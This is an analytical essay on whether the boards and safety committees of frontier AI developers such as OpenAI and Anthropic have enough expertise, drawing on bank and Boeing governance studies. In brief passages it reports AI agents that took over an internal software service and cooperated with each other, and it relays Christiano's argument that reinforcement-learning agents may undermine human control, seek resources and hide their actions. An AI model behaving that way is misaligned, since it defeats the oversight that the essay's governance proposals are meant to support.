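A sensible minimum for everyone on a board's safety committee would be level 2 in each severe risk, on the illustrative 0-to-4 scale for executives. For the gravest risks, at least one member should reach level 3 and be able to find a flaw in a specialist's analysis. Boards seldom need level 4, because if the directors are the only people in the company who can make a sound decision about containment, they should hire a better head of security.

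Anybody can learn to ask how often the evaluators ran a test, who on the staff disagreed with the recommendation, and what result would have stopped the release, but recognising a bad answer is harder. A director at level 1 will probably accept "the model failed all 50 attempts" as proof of safety, while one at level 2 should know that 50 failures can prove little.

Whether a director asks the right question also depends on what they have worked on. If two directors had been told in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal software service, one from corporate IT would have asked whether the service was now secure, while one who had worked on alignment would have asked why the agents were cooperating.

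A good safety leader may still make a poor director. Some would try to manage the safety team themselves, or be too lenient about methods they invented. Directors also need qualities that research doesn't teach, such as the ability to work out what an executive stands to gain from a launch and the willingness to dismiss a chief executive.

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had fired him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had included OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and an AI policy researcher, Helen Toner, so ignorance of AI was not its main weakness. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so the episode is a poor test of how a board would handle a dangerous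 model. But it is good evidence that the legal power to remove a chief executive can be of little use when staff and investors want him to stay.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with four directors: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). As chief executive, Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it more independent and Zico Kolter became its chair.

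Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety and robustness, according to India Education Diary's *OpenAI Welcomes Carnegie Mellon's Kolter to Board of Directors*. Robustness means, roughly, that a model keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to fool it. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June 2024. He was the longest-serving commander of US Cyber Command and also ran the National Security Agency, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board*. That experience equips him to judge whether a government's hackers could get past OpenAI's defences. Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, added legal experience.

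It is unclear how many of the 2024 members remain. When the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the commercial company, announced a new member in September 2026, it named only him and Kolter.

The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, but it also oversees safety and security across the commercial company, OpenAI Group. Stokel-Walker reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release. It can do so even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is valuable because the thresholds use words such as "meaningful", and the executives who apply them may be too generous. The Foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

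OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the committee the final say. Both descriptions can be true if Altman decides and the committee can overrule him. But if the committee has only a veto, it has to learn of a decision it might reject in time to block it. If every major release needed its approval, it would automatically review each one.

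Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law and non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, which reduces this conflict of interest, and the agreement with California lets him observe the commercial board's meetings.

The public knows little about how the committee uses its powers. By September 2026 Kolter had not commented publicly on that year's security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's response, according to Сизов. It is also unclear when the committee learned of the warnings that came before the Hugging Face hack, and even expert members could not have acted on warnings they had not been told about.

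### Paul Christiano's appointment

The new member in September 2026 was Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later worked on testing frontier models at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

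He joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He also attends meetings of the commercial board as a non-voting observer, so he can hear about a launch while the company is still planning it.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he believes that rapid progress in AI could cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion".

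Christiano's argument starts with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate this research fully within 18 months, and Christiano's forecast ranges from several months to several years. Once the research is automated, each improvement in the models also improves the automated researchers developing the next ones. If that feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

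Christiano also argues that training AI agents with reinforcement learning could lead them to undermine human control, seek resources and hide what they have done, because it rewards them for getting as high a score as they can. He thinks the recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical possibility. Much faster progress would leave less time to fix the problem and make any failure more serious.

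He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He presents these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model, so fellow directors shouldn't treat them as measurements. Other specialists would give very different figures. The rest of the board can still use his estimates to judge how seriously he will take a warning about loss of control. The board should want someone who can explain why he disagrees with management.

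Christiano says that his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. That standard is sensible for the committee too. For instance, OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee reviewed in a year and how many it delayed or changed, without revealing anything sensitive about the models.

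Because of the appointment, the US government also lost the help of one of its leading experts in the work it needed him for. Christiano is still a senior technical adviser there, but the OpenAI Foundation says that he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026 and joined the stock market on 19 November. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

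When Vas Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, the company listed the other directors as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* leaves Kreps off its later list but does not report that he resigned.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has deep knowledge of AI, but he can't independently oversee his own decisions. The board's safety and risk committee is partly responsible for that oversight. Its members are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report.

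Narasimhan is a physician who runs the drug company Novartis and once led its drug development. Pharmaceutical biology is useful preparation for judging some evidence about biological risk, though it differs from weapons biology. Anyone who has overseen clinical trials should quickly notice when a trial with novices is too small to be reassuring. He also knows what it is like to hold back a valuable product until the safety data are good enough. But running Novartis, which operates in about 120 countries, is a full-time job, and frontier developers can release several major models a year.

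Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reports that Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a senior official in the first Trump administration. He brings experience of financial controls and government. Neither man is known for work on alignment or containment, the two areas in which Anthropic had serious trouble in 2026. Both may have learned a good deal since they joined, and the committee may have expert advisers, but their biographies aren't evidence of either.

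The trustees are supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, comes from global health. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* names three others: former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine, and physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026. Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so he should be very good at asking whether data support a conclusion. That skill is helpful in any field, but he isn't an alignment researcher.

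The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' known backgrounds support that view, but the Trust's main job is to choose directors, and people can choose well in a field they don't practise if they take good advice. A stronger complaint is that the trustees have not put a specialist in AI safety on the two-person safety committee.

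The Trust also has limited direct power. It advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, but it can't dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors it appoints, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the public offering to put growing pressure on the whole structure.

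Anthropic's prospectus also leaves it unclear who would settle a dispute over a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. OpenAI's committee has a written power to halt a release, which is an advantage regardless of how well the committee has used it.

### Google, Meta and xAI

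The councils, senior decision-makers and risk owners that these three companies described in their 2025 safety frameworks sit below the board. These people may be highly expert, but they are part of the management that a board is supposed to question.

Google's parent, Alphabet, has had directors with relevant scientific knowledge. In 2025 its chair was the computer scientist John Hennessy, and its directors included Frances Arnold, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on enzymes. Arnold would be well placed to question a biological evaluation, though this does not mean Alphabet has asked her to.

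At Meta and xAI, outsiders have little leverage over the board. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The same article says that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands when it went public. All three parent companies are listed and publish their directors' biographies. But those directors also oversee advertising, phones or rockets, and their biographies can't show how much time they spend on AI risk.

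### Known specialists for each risk

The table compares members' professional backgrounds with the four risks in the EU Code, for the three bodies whose membership is best documented. It counts only publicly known backgrounds, so a blank area doesn't prove that nobody on the body understands the risk.

| Body | CBRN | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | No known specialist | Kolter and Christiano | Nakasone, if he is still a member | No known specialist |
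| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Narasimhan, from medicine | No known specialist | No known specialist | No known specialist |
| Anthropic's Trust | Shah, from global health | No known specialist | Fontaine, from security policy | No known specialist |

OpenAI's committee is strongest on loss of control and has two people who could challenge each other about it. Christiano's government work also covered model capabilities that matter for national security, which may help with weapons risks. Anthropic's strongest area is biology, but even there the expertise matches the risk only indirectly. None of the bodies has a known expert in manipulation, which is also the risk that developers' own policies cover least.

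OpenAI and Anthropic could each improve their committee by adding expertise the other's already has. OpenAI's committee would benefit from someone who has run trials on people, and Anthropic's from an alignment researcher and a security specialist.

### The debate over expert directors

Executives know more than the board about their company's models and have reasons to favour a launch. If no director can check what they say, oversight depends on the executives' candour. A director with technical expertise can notice when a summary omits the most important test, and staff with a technical worry may be more willing to raise it with someone who will understand it.

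*Board Oversight of AI*, by Gesser, Juergens and Regner, makes the best-developed case against giving an AI expert a board seat. The three are partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton and write about companies in general. They point out that few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the qualities of a good public-company director, and that AI experts, who often come from the technology industry, may have investments or business ties that create conflicts of interest. Using a seat for an AI expert may also leave the board without someone who understands another serious risk.

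The main concern about appointing an AI expert to a board is the effect on the other directors. They may defer to the expert and stop challenging management themselves. They also have less reason to learn about AI over time. The board then has one opinion instead of several, and it may be worse off than before the appointment if the expert is wrong or leaves.

Gesser and colleagues say that AI is central enough to justify an expert director at only a very small percentage of companies. Anthropic and OpenAI plainly belong to that percentage, so in their case the argument favors having one. An airline might reasonably manage without an AI researcher on its board, but a company whose only important product is AI has much less reason to go without one.

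Candidates are scarce, as Christiano's recusal from government work illustrates, and companies make the shortage worse by looking for one person with expertise in every area. A virologist who has never trained a model can still question a biological evaluation, and a retired intelligence officer can question a security plan.

Having several experts also reduces deference, provided they think for themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that each expert has a 60% chance of spotting a flaw in a release assessment. Two working independently would catch it 84% of the time, and three about 94%. If the second and third follow the first, the chance stays at 60%. A committee should therefore collect its members' written views before the most eminent one speaks. The real gain would probably still be smaller than in this example, because two alignment researchers who trained in the same small field may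 share a blind spot.

The usual alternative to appointing an expert director is to hire outside advisers. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully selected experts, on matters they reasonably believe to be within those people's competence. Gesser and colleagues describe this as a defence against claims that directors were careless. A board can therefore hire a biologist for a week instead of giving one a seat.

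However, advisers usually answer the question the board asks, and a board that doesn't understand the subject may ask the wrong one. If executives choose and pay the advisers, the advisers may also want to please them to get the next contract. A safety committee with its own budget and the right to choose its own advisers would avoid much of this conflict of interest, but it would do less to help the board ask the right questions.

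Training fills part of the gap. Gesser and colleagues think all directors should have basic AI literacy, and recommend regular briefings from managers and outsiders. A day with evaluators, reading raw results and trying to find a planted error, could plausibly take a capable director from level 1 to level 2. But it won't enable that director to find a subtle flaw that the company's own specialists missed.

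The best arrangement for a frontier developer is probably two or three specialists in different risks on the safety committee, training for every director, and independent advisers to cover the remaining gaps. The risk that other directors will defer to a lone expert is a good reason to appoint more than one, but not a good reason to appoint none. The specialists should be a minority of the full board, which still needs people who understand finance, law and how to manage a chief executive.

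### The duty to monitor in Delaware

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts largely define what directors owe the company. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's commercial company. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter and the interests of the people it affects.

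In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware court explained that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system for informing them whether the company obeys the law. Under later decisions, directors can fail in this duty either by not setting up a reporting system or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring the information it produces.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to the board of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Listeria in the company's products killed three people in 2015. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass on such warnings. Blue Bell argued that it followed food safety regulations and that managers ran a safety programme. The court found this insufficient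 because the board itself had made no effort to monitor the most important risk to a company that only makes food. It let the lawsuit continue but did not rule that the directors were liable. A Delaware judge applied similar reasoning to Boeing's board in 2021.

Containment and dangerous capabilities are arguably as central to a frontier developer as listeria is to an ice cream company. A board that left them entirely to managers would take a legal risk, even if those managers complied with every part of the EU Code. Delaware courts have been more willing to apply the duty of oversight to breaches of law than to ordinary business risks. Now that California and the EU have written some AI safety duties into law, that distinction probably protects directors less than before.

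The duty does little to ensure that boards have expertise. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, which is very hard. A board that meets regularly about safety and reads the reports but misunderstands them has probably met its obligations. Worse, it is hard to accuse directors of consciously ignoring a warning they didn't recognise.

A specialist may even face more legal risk than the colleagues who rely on her. In *Emerging Communications*, a 2004 buyout case, a Delaware court held a director with specialised financial knowledge liable partly because he had reason to know the price was unfair. Several less expert directors who had also approved the buyout escaped liability. One buyout case doesn't mean AI experts on boards will lose lawsuits, but a cautious candidate might well ask about it before accepting a seat.

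These suits also protect the public only indirectly. Shareholders normally bring them on the company's behalf, to recover what the company lost. If a model hurt thousands of people but cost its developer little, there would be little to recover.

### What companies must disclose about expertise

American securities law addresses directors' expertise most directly in finance. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The rules that followed require a listed company to disclose whether its audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, includes at least one financial expert and, if not, to explain why.

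The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines the expert by what the person can do. He or she must:

- understand accounting principles and financial statements
- be able to assess how those principles apply to estimates and reserves
- have experience of preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating accounts as complex as the company's, or of supervising people who do
- understand internal controls over financial reporting
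- understand what an audit committee does

The person can acquire these abilities by working as an accountant or finance chief, by supervising someone in such a role, or through other relevant experience. Under the rule, naming an expert doesn't increase that person's legal duties or reduce those of the other committee members. This provision directly addresses the problem of deference, though directors may still defer to the expert.

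Nasdaq, the exchange on which Anthropic applied to list, also requires every audit committee member to be able to read financial statements. Requiring basic knowledge of every member and deeper expertise of at least one is a good model for a safety committee. An AI safety committee would need more than one kind of expert, because someone who can find a flaw in a virology trial can't be expected to find one in a network diagram too.

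These rules may already influence whom developers recruit. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). It has since added two finance executives to its board, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of Bank of New York Mellon, and Vince chairs the audit committee (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*). Any company preparing to go public would want such people, so the rules can't be the only reason for these appointments. But no equivalent rule requires OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee has a biologist.

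In March 2022 the SEC proposed requiring companies to disclose whether any director had expertise in cybersecurity. It dropped this requirement from the final rule in July 2023. Companies must instead describe how the board oversees cyber risk, which managers are responsible for it and what relevant expertise those managers have. The SEC reasoned that managers do most of the work on cybersecurity, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy can often oversee technical matters without being specialists.

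That reasoning is fair for a typical company, which can compare its defences with established standards and hire one of many firms to test them. It is less convincing for a frontier developer, whose managers may be among the few people who understand the risk. The half of the rule that the SEC kept would still be useful for AI. If developers had to describe the expertise of the people who manage loss of control or biological risk, outsiders would not have to piece together OpenAI's safety organisation from leaks and two-sentence denials.

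If the cyber rule is unchanged when Anthropic's first annual report is due in early 2027, the company will have to describe the expertise of the managers who protect its systems, but not of those who judge whether its models are safe.

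## Evidence from banking and aviation on expertise and risk

Rules that make companies disclose their directors' expertise rest on the assumption that expertise reduces harm. Frontier developers are too few and too new for anyone to test this on them. Banks are easier to study because there are thousands of them, they publish their directors' careers, and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 hit most of them at about the same time. Aviation has fewer disasters to compare, but investigators examine each one closely.

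Bank boards normally include few outside directors with banking experience. For *Boards of Banks*, Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2025) collected the careers of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks between 2000 and 2020. The median bank had seven outside directors, one of whom had banking experience. The paper also recounts the cases of two failed banks. In 2007, only one director of Lehman Brothers had previously worked in banking, while others came from theatre and broadcasting. Several commentators blamed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 on a similar lack of expertise. But most banks in the sample didn't collapse, so to learn whether expertise matters, researchers have to compare banks that lost a lot with banks that lost less.

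### Financial experience at German banks

Germany is a good place to compare bank boards because private and state-owned banks compete there under the same regulations but have very different people on their boards. These supervisory boards appoint and oversee the banks' executives. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, studied the 29 largest German banks, 13 of them state-owned.

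Hau and Thum checked the biographies of 593 supervisory directors against 14 criteria and gave each director a point for each one met. Three criteria concerned education, six financial experience and five management experience. For the 25 banks with usable figures, they compared each board's average score with that bank's losses from January 2007 to September 2008, as a share of its assets.

Of the directors who represented the owners, 37% at private banks had worked in financial markets, compared with 10% at state-owned banks, where nearly half were politicians or senior officials. Relative to their size, the state-owned banks lost two to three times as much as the private banks.

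Only financial experience had a statistically significant link to losses. A bank whose board scored one standard deviation higher on it lost about 37% less relative to its assets. (Hau and Thum give 46%, but they treat a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) Degrees and general management experience had no clear link to losses. This is a reason to ask what an executive has worked on before counting their qualifications.

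The sample of 25 banks is very small. One of them, IKB, lost 10.2% of its assets, while the next worst lost 2.9%, so IKB alone may have strongly affected the result. Reckless chief executives might also have both caused the losses and picked weak boards. To test this, Hau and Thum looked only at differences in board experience that came from state ownership and political appointments, which a chief executive can't control. Less experienced boards were still linked to larger losses. But the test works only if state ownership affected losses solely through the board's experience. State-owned banks also appear to have earned less from ordinary business, which may have pushed them into riskier investments whoever sat on their boards.

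In a follow-up, *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024), Hau, Radach and Thum list more than a dozen later studies from several continents. They conclude that competent boards are associated with better performance, but concede that this is "not direct evidence of causality". Many of the studies measured profitability, such as return on assets, which is a poor guide to harm because a bank can raise its profits for years by taking more risk.

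The follow-up also shows that a legal requirement can achieve little. Since 2009, German law has required a bank's supervisory board to have enough collective knowledge and experience to do its job. By 2023, scores at the 17 banks still in the sample had risen only slightly. The regulator had rejected very few candidates since 2010.

### Experts who went with more risk

In the US, by contrast, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), gives more detail.

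The draft covers 2003 to 2008 and includes between 193 and 322 institutions a year, all with assets above $1 billion. Its broad definition of an expert includes anyone who had worked at a financial institution, professional investors, the finance chiefs of ordinary companies, and professors of accounting or business. By this definition, experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008.

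Bank shares in the sample fell by an average of 40% in 2007 and 2008. One standard deviation more expertise was associated with a further 5% drop. At large banks, having more experts was also associated with less capital to absorb losses, but not with more property lending. In 2006, before the crisis, banks with more experts on their boards had better share returns, so expertise would have looked beneficial to an investor at the time.

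When Minton and colleagues accounted for each bank's loans, deposits and mortgage holdings, the link between expertise and crisis share returns disappeared in the full sample and remained only among the larger banks. Banks that wanted to take risks may have recruited experts, and might have done even worse without them. Share returns also measure shareholders' losses rather than the public's. Whether a bank took government rescue money is a closer measure of public harm, and expertise had no significant link to it, but this measure is imperfect because fairly healthy banks took the money as well.

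Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 German regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk and performed no better, so the contrast with Hau and Thum isn't simply a difference between two countries. Froneberg and colleagues suspect that entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

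The definition of expertise probably explains part of the disagreement. Nuno Fernandes and Eliezer Fich also studied US banks in the crisis, but they measured directors' years of banking experience. Minton and colleagues acknowledge that these results were "very different" from their own. In a later version of the study, which Hau and colleagues summarise, directors' "internal" financial experience, presumably gained at the bank itself, was associated with better crisis returns and more capital. External experience showed no clear effect. A newly recruited expert may need years to learn where a particular company's risks lie.

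### Authority for the people who restrain risk

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of risk management at 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. They used public filings to assess how well each board oversaw risk, whether one officer managed risk for the whole company, and how important that officer was.

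Their main outcome was tail risk, which they calculated as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. Tail risk is a more suitable measure here than average profit because a risk officer's main job is to prevent very large losses. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

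Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the banks from 1995 to 2010 and compared each bank with itself over time. A bank's tail risk was lower after years in which its index was higher. Permanent differences between banks can't explain this, but it could arise if a bank that becomes more cautious cuts its risks and strengthens its risk office at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli think this happens, although their further tests suggest it isn't the whole explanation.

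Banks with more finance veterans among their independent directors scored lower on the index. Ellul and Yerramilli suggest that banks treat financial expertise on the board and a strong risk office as substitutes, perhaps because a board that knows the business sees less need for the risk office. Given what Minton and colleagues found, that looks like a mistake. A frontier developer that appoints a famous researcher to its board should be careful not to treat the appointment as a substitute for strong safety staff.

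Going through a crisis didn't reliably lead banks to fix weak risk management. The banks with the highest tail risk in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen it any faster. Investors gave them little reason to, because stronger risk management went with better share returns only during crisis years. A listed AI developer may face the same problem, since its shareholders may value safety staff only after something has gone wrong.

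Reporting lines also seem to matter. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) studied up to 372 US banks. It found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board, not to the chief executive, had significantly better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008. The usual measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had either no significant link to performance or a negative one.

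A board that insists on hearing directly from its risk officer is probably more careful in other ways too, so changing the reporting line alone might achieve much less than this result suggests. The result is still a reason for a frontier developer not to have its risk monitor report to the head of research, even though the EU Code allows this.

Boards can also set risk limits in advance. *Risk governance* studied US bank holding companies after regulators had demanded higher standards, and found that banks whose boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept performed significantly better. The EU Code's risk limits follow the same principle, though a limit on described scenarios is harder to check than a bank's limit on losses.

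### Why expertise can increase risk-taking

Minton and colleagues considered whether powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve their plans, and found no evidence of it. In their 2011 summary, they suggest two other explanations. The experts may have been more comfortable with complex products because they understood them, and they may also have understood how much shareholders stood to gain from risk.

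To illustrate the second explanation with invented numbers, suppose a bank lends €100, of which €5 comes from shareholders and €95 from depositors whose savings the government insures. A safe strategy earns €1 for certain. A risky one has a 90% chance of earning €5 and a 10% chance of losing €50.

For everyone together, the risky strategy loses money on average:

0.9 × €5 − 0.1 × €50 = −€0.50

But shareholders can't lose more than the €5 they put in, so their average result is:

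0.9 × €5 − 0.1 × €5 = +€4

The government covers the remaining €45 when the gamble fails. A director who works for the shareholders and can do this calculation will prefer the gamble to the safe €1, while one who can't might have blocked it out of nervousness.

This helps reconcile the studies. At German state-owned banks, many directors knew so little about financial markets that executives could probably have persuaded them to approve almost anything, and some knowledge would have protected them. At large American banks, the experts could judge the risks, and how they used that ability depended on whom they served. A risk officer with direct access to the board has a different job, and in a well-run bank doesn't earn more when risky bets pay off. No single study tested this whole explanation, but it fits most of the results.

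Frontier developers have a similar imbalance. A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, while a serious attack using its model could cost other people far more. A director who has spent a career making models more capable may resemble the American finance experts, who were well able to follow the technical case for a launch and inclined to accept it. Someone who has worked in containment or tested models for dangerous abilities is closer to a risk officer. A skills matrix that lists both under "AI expertise" would hide this difference. Recording who holds shares or options that gain value from a release would also help.

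### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly forced the plane's nose down, as LexPlug's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* recounts. The software was acting on false readings from a single sensor. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar failure and killed 157 people.

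Boeing's board included people who knew aviation. Its chairman and chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was an aerospace engineer. David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, and Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines. Other directors came from insurance, pharmaceuticals, energy and politics.

Shareholders sued the directors for failing in their duty to monitor the company. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that there was no established process for passing employees' safety complaints to the directors.

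In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the shareholders' case go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The judge concluded that the shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board had set up no way to oversee safety before the first crash and had ignored warning signs between the first crash and the second (The D&O Diary, *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021). She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). At that stage a court assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not find the directors at fault.

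In 2019 Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of business units. The directors settled the lawsuit in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The settlement required Boeing to add a director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, keep at least three such directors, and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

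In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off, though nobody died. Boeing's workers had removed the panel at the factory and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight. In February 2024, an expert review ordered by Congress also reported a "disconnect" over safety culture between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff.

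Boeing therefore had an accident rooted in poor oversight more than four years after it created the safety committee, and after it had accepted a binding requirement for expert directors. The reforms may have prevented other accidents, which nobody can count. But even a director who understands aircraft depends on someone to report that mechanics are reinstalling parts without the paperwork. OpenAI had much the same problem with the early warnings about its agents' message board.

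### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Weill, Woerner and Banner report in *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance* that companies with AI-savvy boards had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average. This figure may appeal to companies looking for proof that directors should understand AI, but it measures financial returns, not harm, and the experts in Minton and colleagues' study were also associated with good returns in 2006.

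The bank studies are more relevant, but nearly all of their findings are correlations. Bank losses also appear in the accounts within a year or two, whereas a frontier developer could make poor decisions about weapons risk for years without anything visible going wrong, and a careful one could be unlucky. Failures at frontier developers may also be too rare to compare. Hau and Thum studied 25 banks and couldn't tell which of their six kinds of financial experience mattered most. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so similar statistics will be of almost no use.

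Expertise is also easier to identify in banking than in AI. "Has worked in a bank" is a fairly clear category, but "has worked on AI safety" covers both people who study deception in models and people who write content policies. Even in banking, the broad and narrow definitions led to different results, so the results of any study that counts "experts" on AI boards will depend heavily on how it defines them.

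The findings about authority probably apply best to frontier developers, because they concern a conflict between people who earn money from a risk and people who restrain it, and these developers clearly have the same conflict. The evidence is good enough to justify precautions that are easy to adopt, such as letting the head of safety report directly to the board, but not a precise rule, such as a minimum number of specialists on a safety committee.

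Developers could produce better evidence by studying near misses, which are much more common than disasters. For each serious warning, a company could record when an employee first noticed the problem, when someone with authority to stop the work heard about it, and what that person did. If several companies kept such records for a few years, researchers could check whether warnings reach decision-makers faster where executives know the subject or where safety staff can go directly to the board.

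## Who audits expertise, and what laws require

Executives who rate their own expertise or keep the records of their own near misses have an interest in how the results look, so someone else has to check those results. That could be the board, an internal audit team, an outside auditor or a regulator. The comparison below is an analytical judgement, not an industry standard.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Technical skill | Finding it is most likely to miss |
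|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board reviewing itself | Board papers and its own discussions, plus whatever executives supply | Low | Whatever the directors happen to have | That no director understood what the board approved |
| Internal audit | Potentially the widest, including interviews, logs and incident records | Medium, since it reports to the board but works for the company | Strong on controls, usually weak on AI models | A decision that followed the procedure but rested on a bad test |
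| External auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Fairly high, but lower if the company chooses and pays | Often high, within a specialty | A gap outside the agreed scope |
| Regulator | Broad legal powers, used only occasionally | High | Uneven, and dependent on recruiting | A weakness that has not yet caused an incident |

An executive might approve a release because the model failed a dangerous task in all 50 attempts, even though 50 failures can prove little. If the directors read the same report and raised no objection, a review of their own work would probably find that they had discussed it properly. An internal auditor would find the right signature, dated before the launch. An outside evaluator would object to the number of attempts but might never learn who relied on them. A regulator might read the report months later. None of these four reviewers would normally compare the test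 result with what the executive thought it meant, which is the comparison needed to find the gap in expertise.

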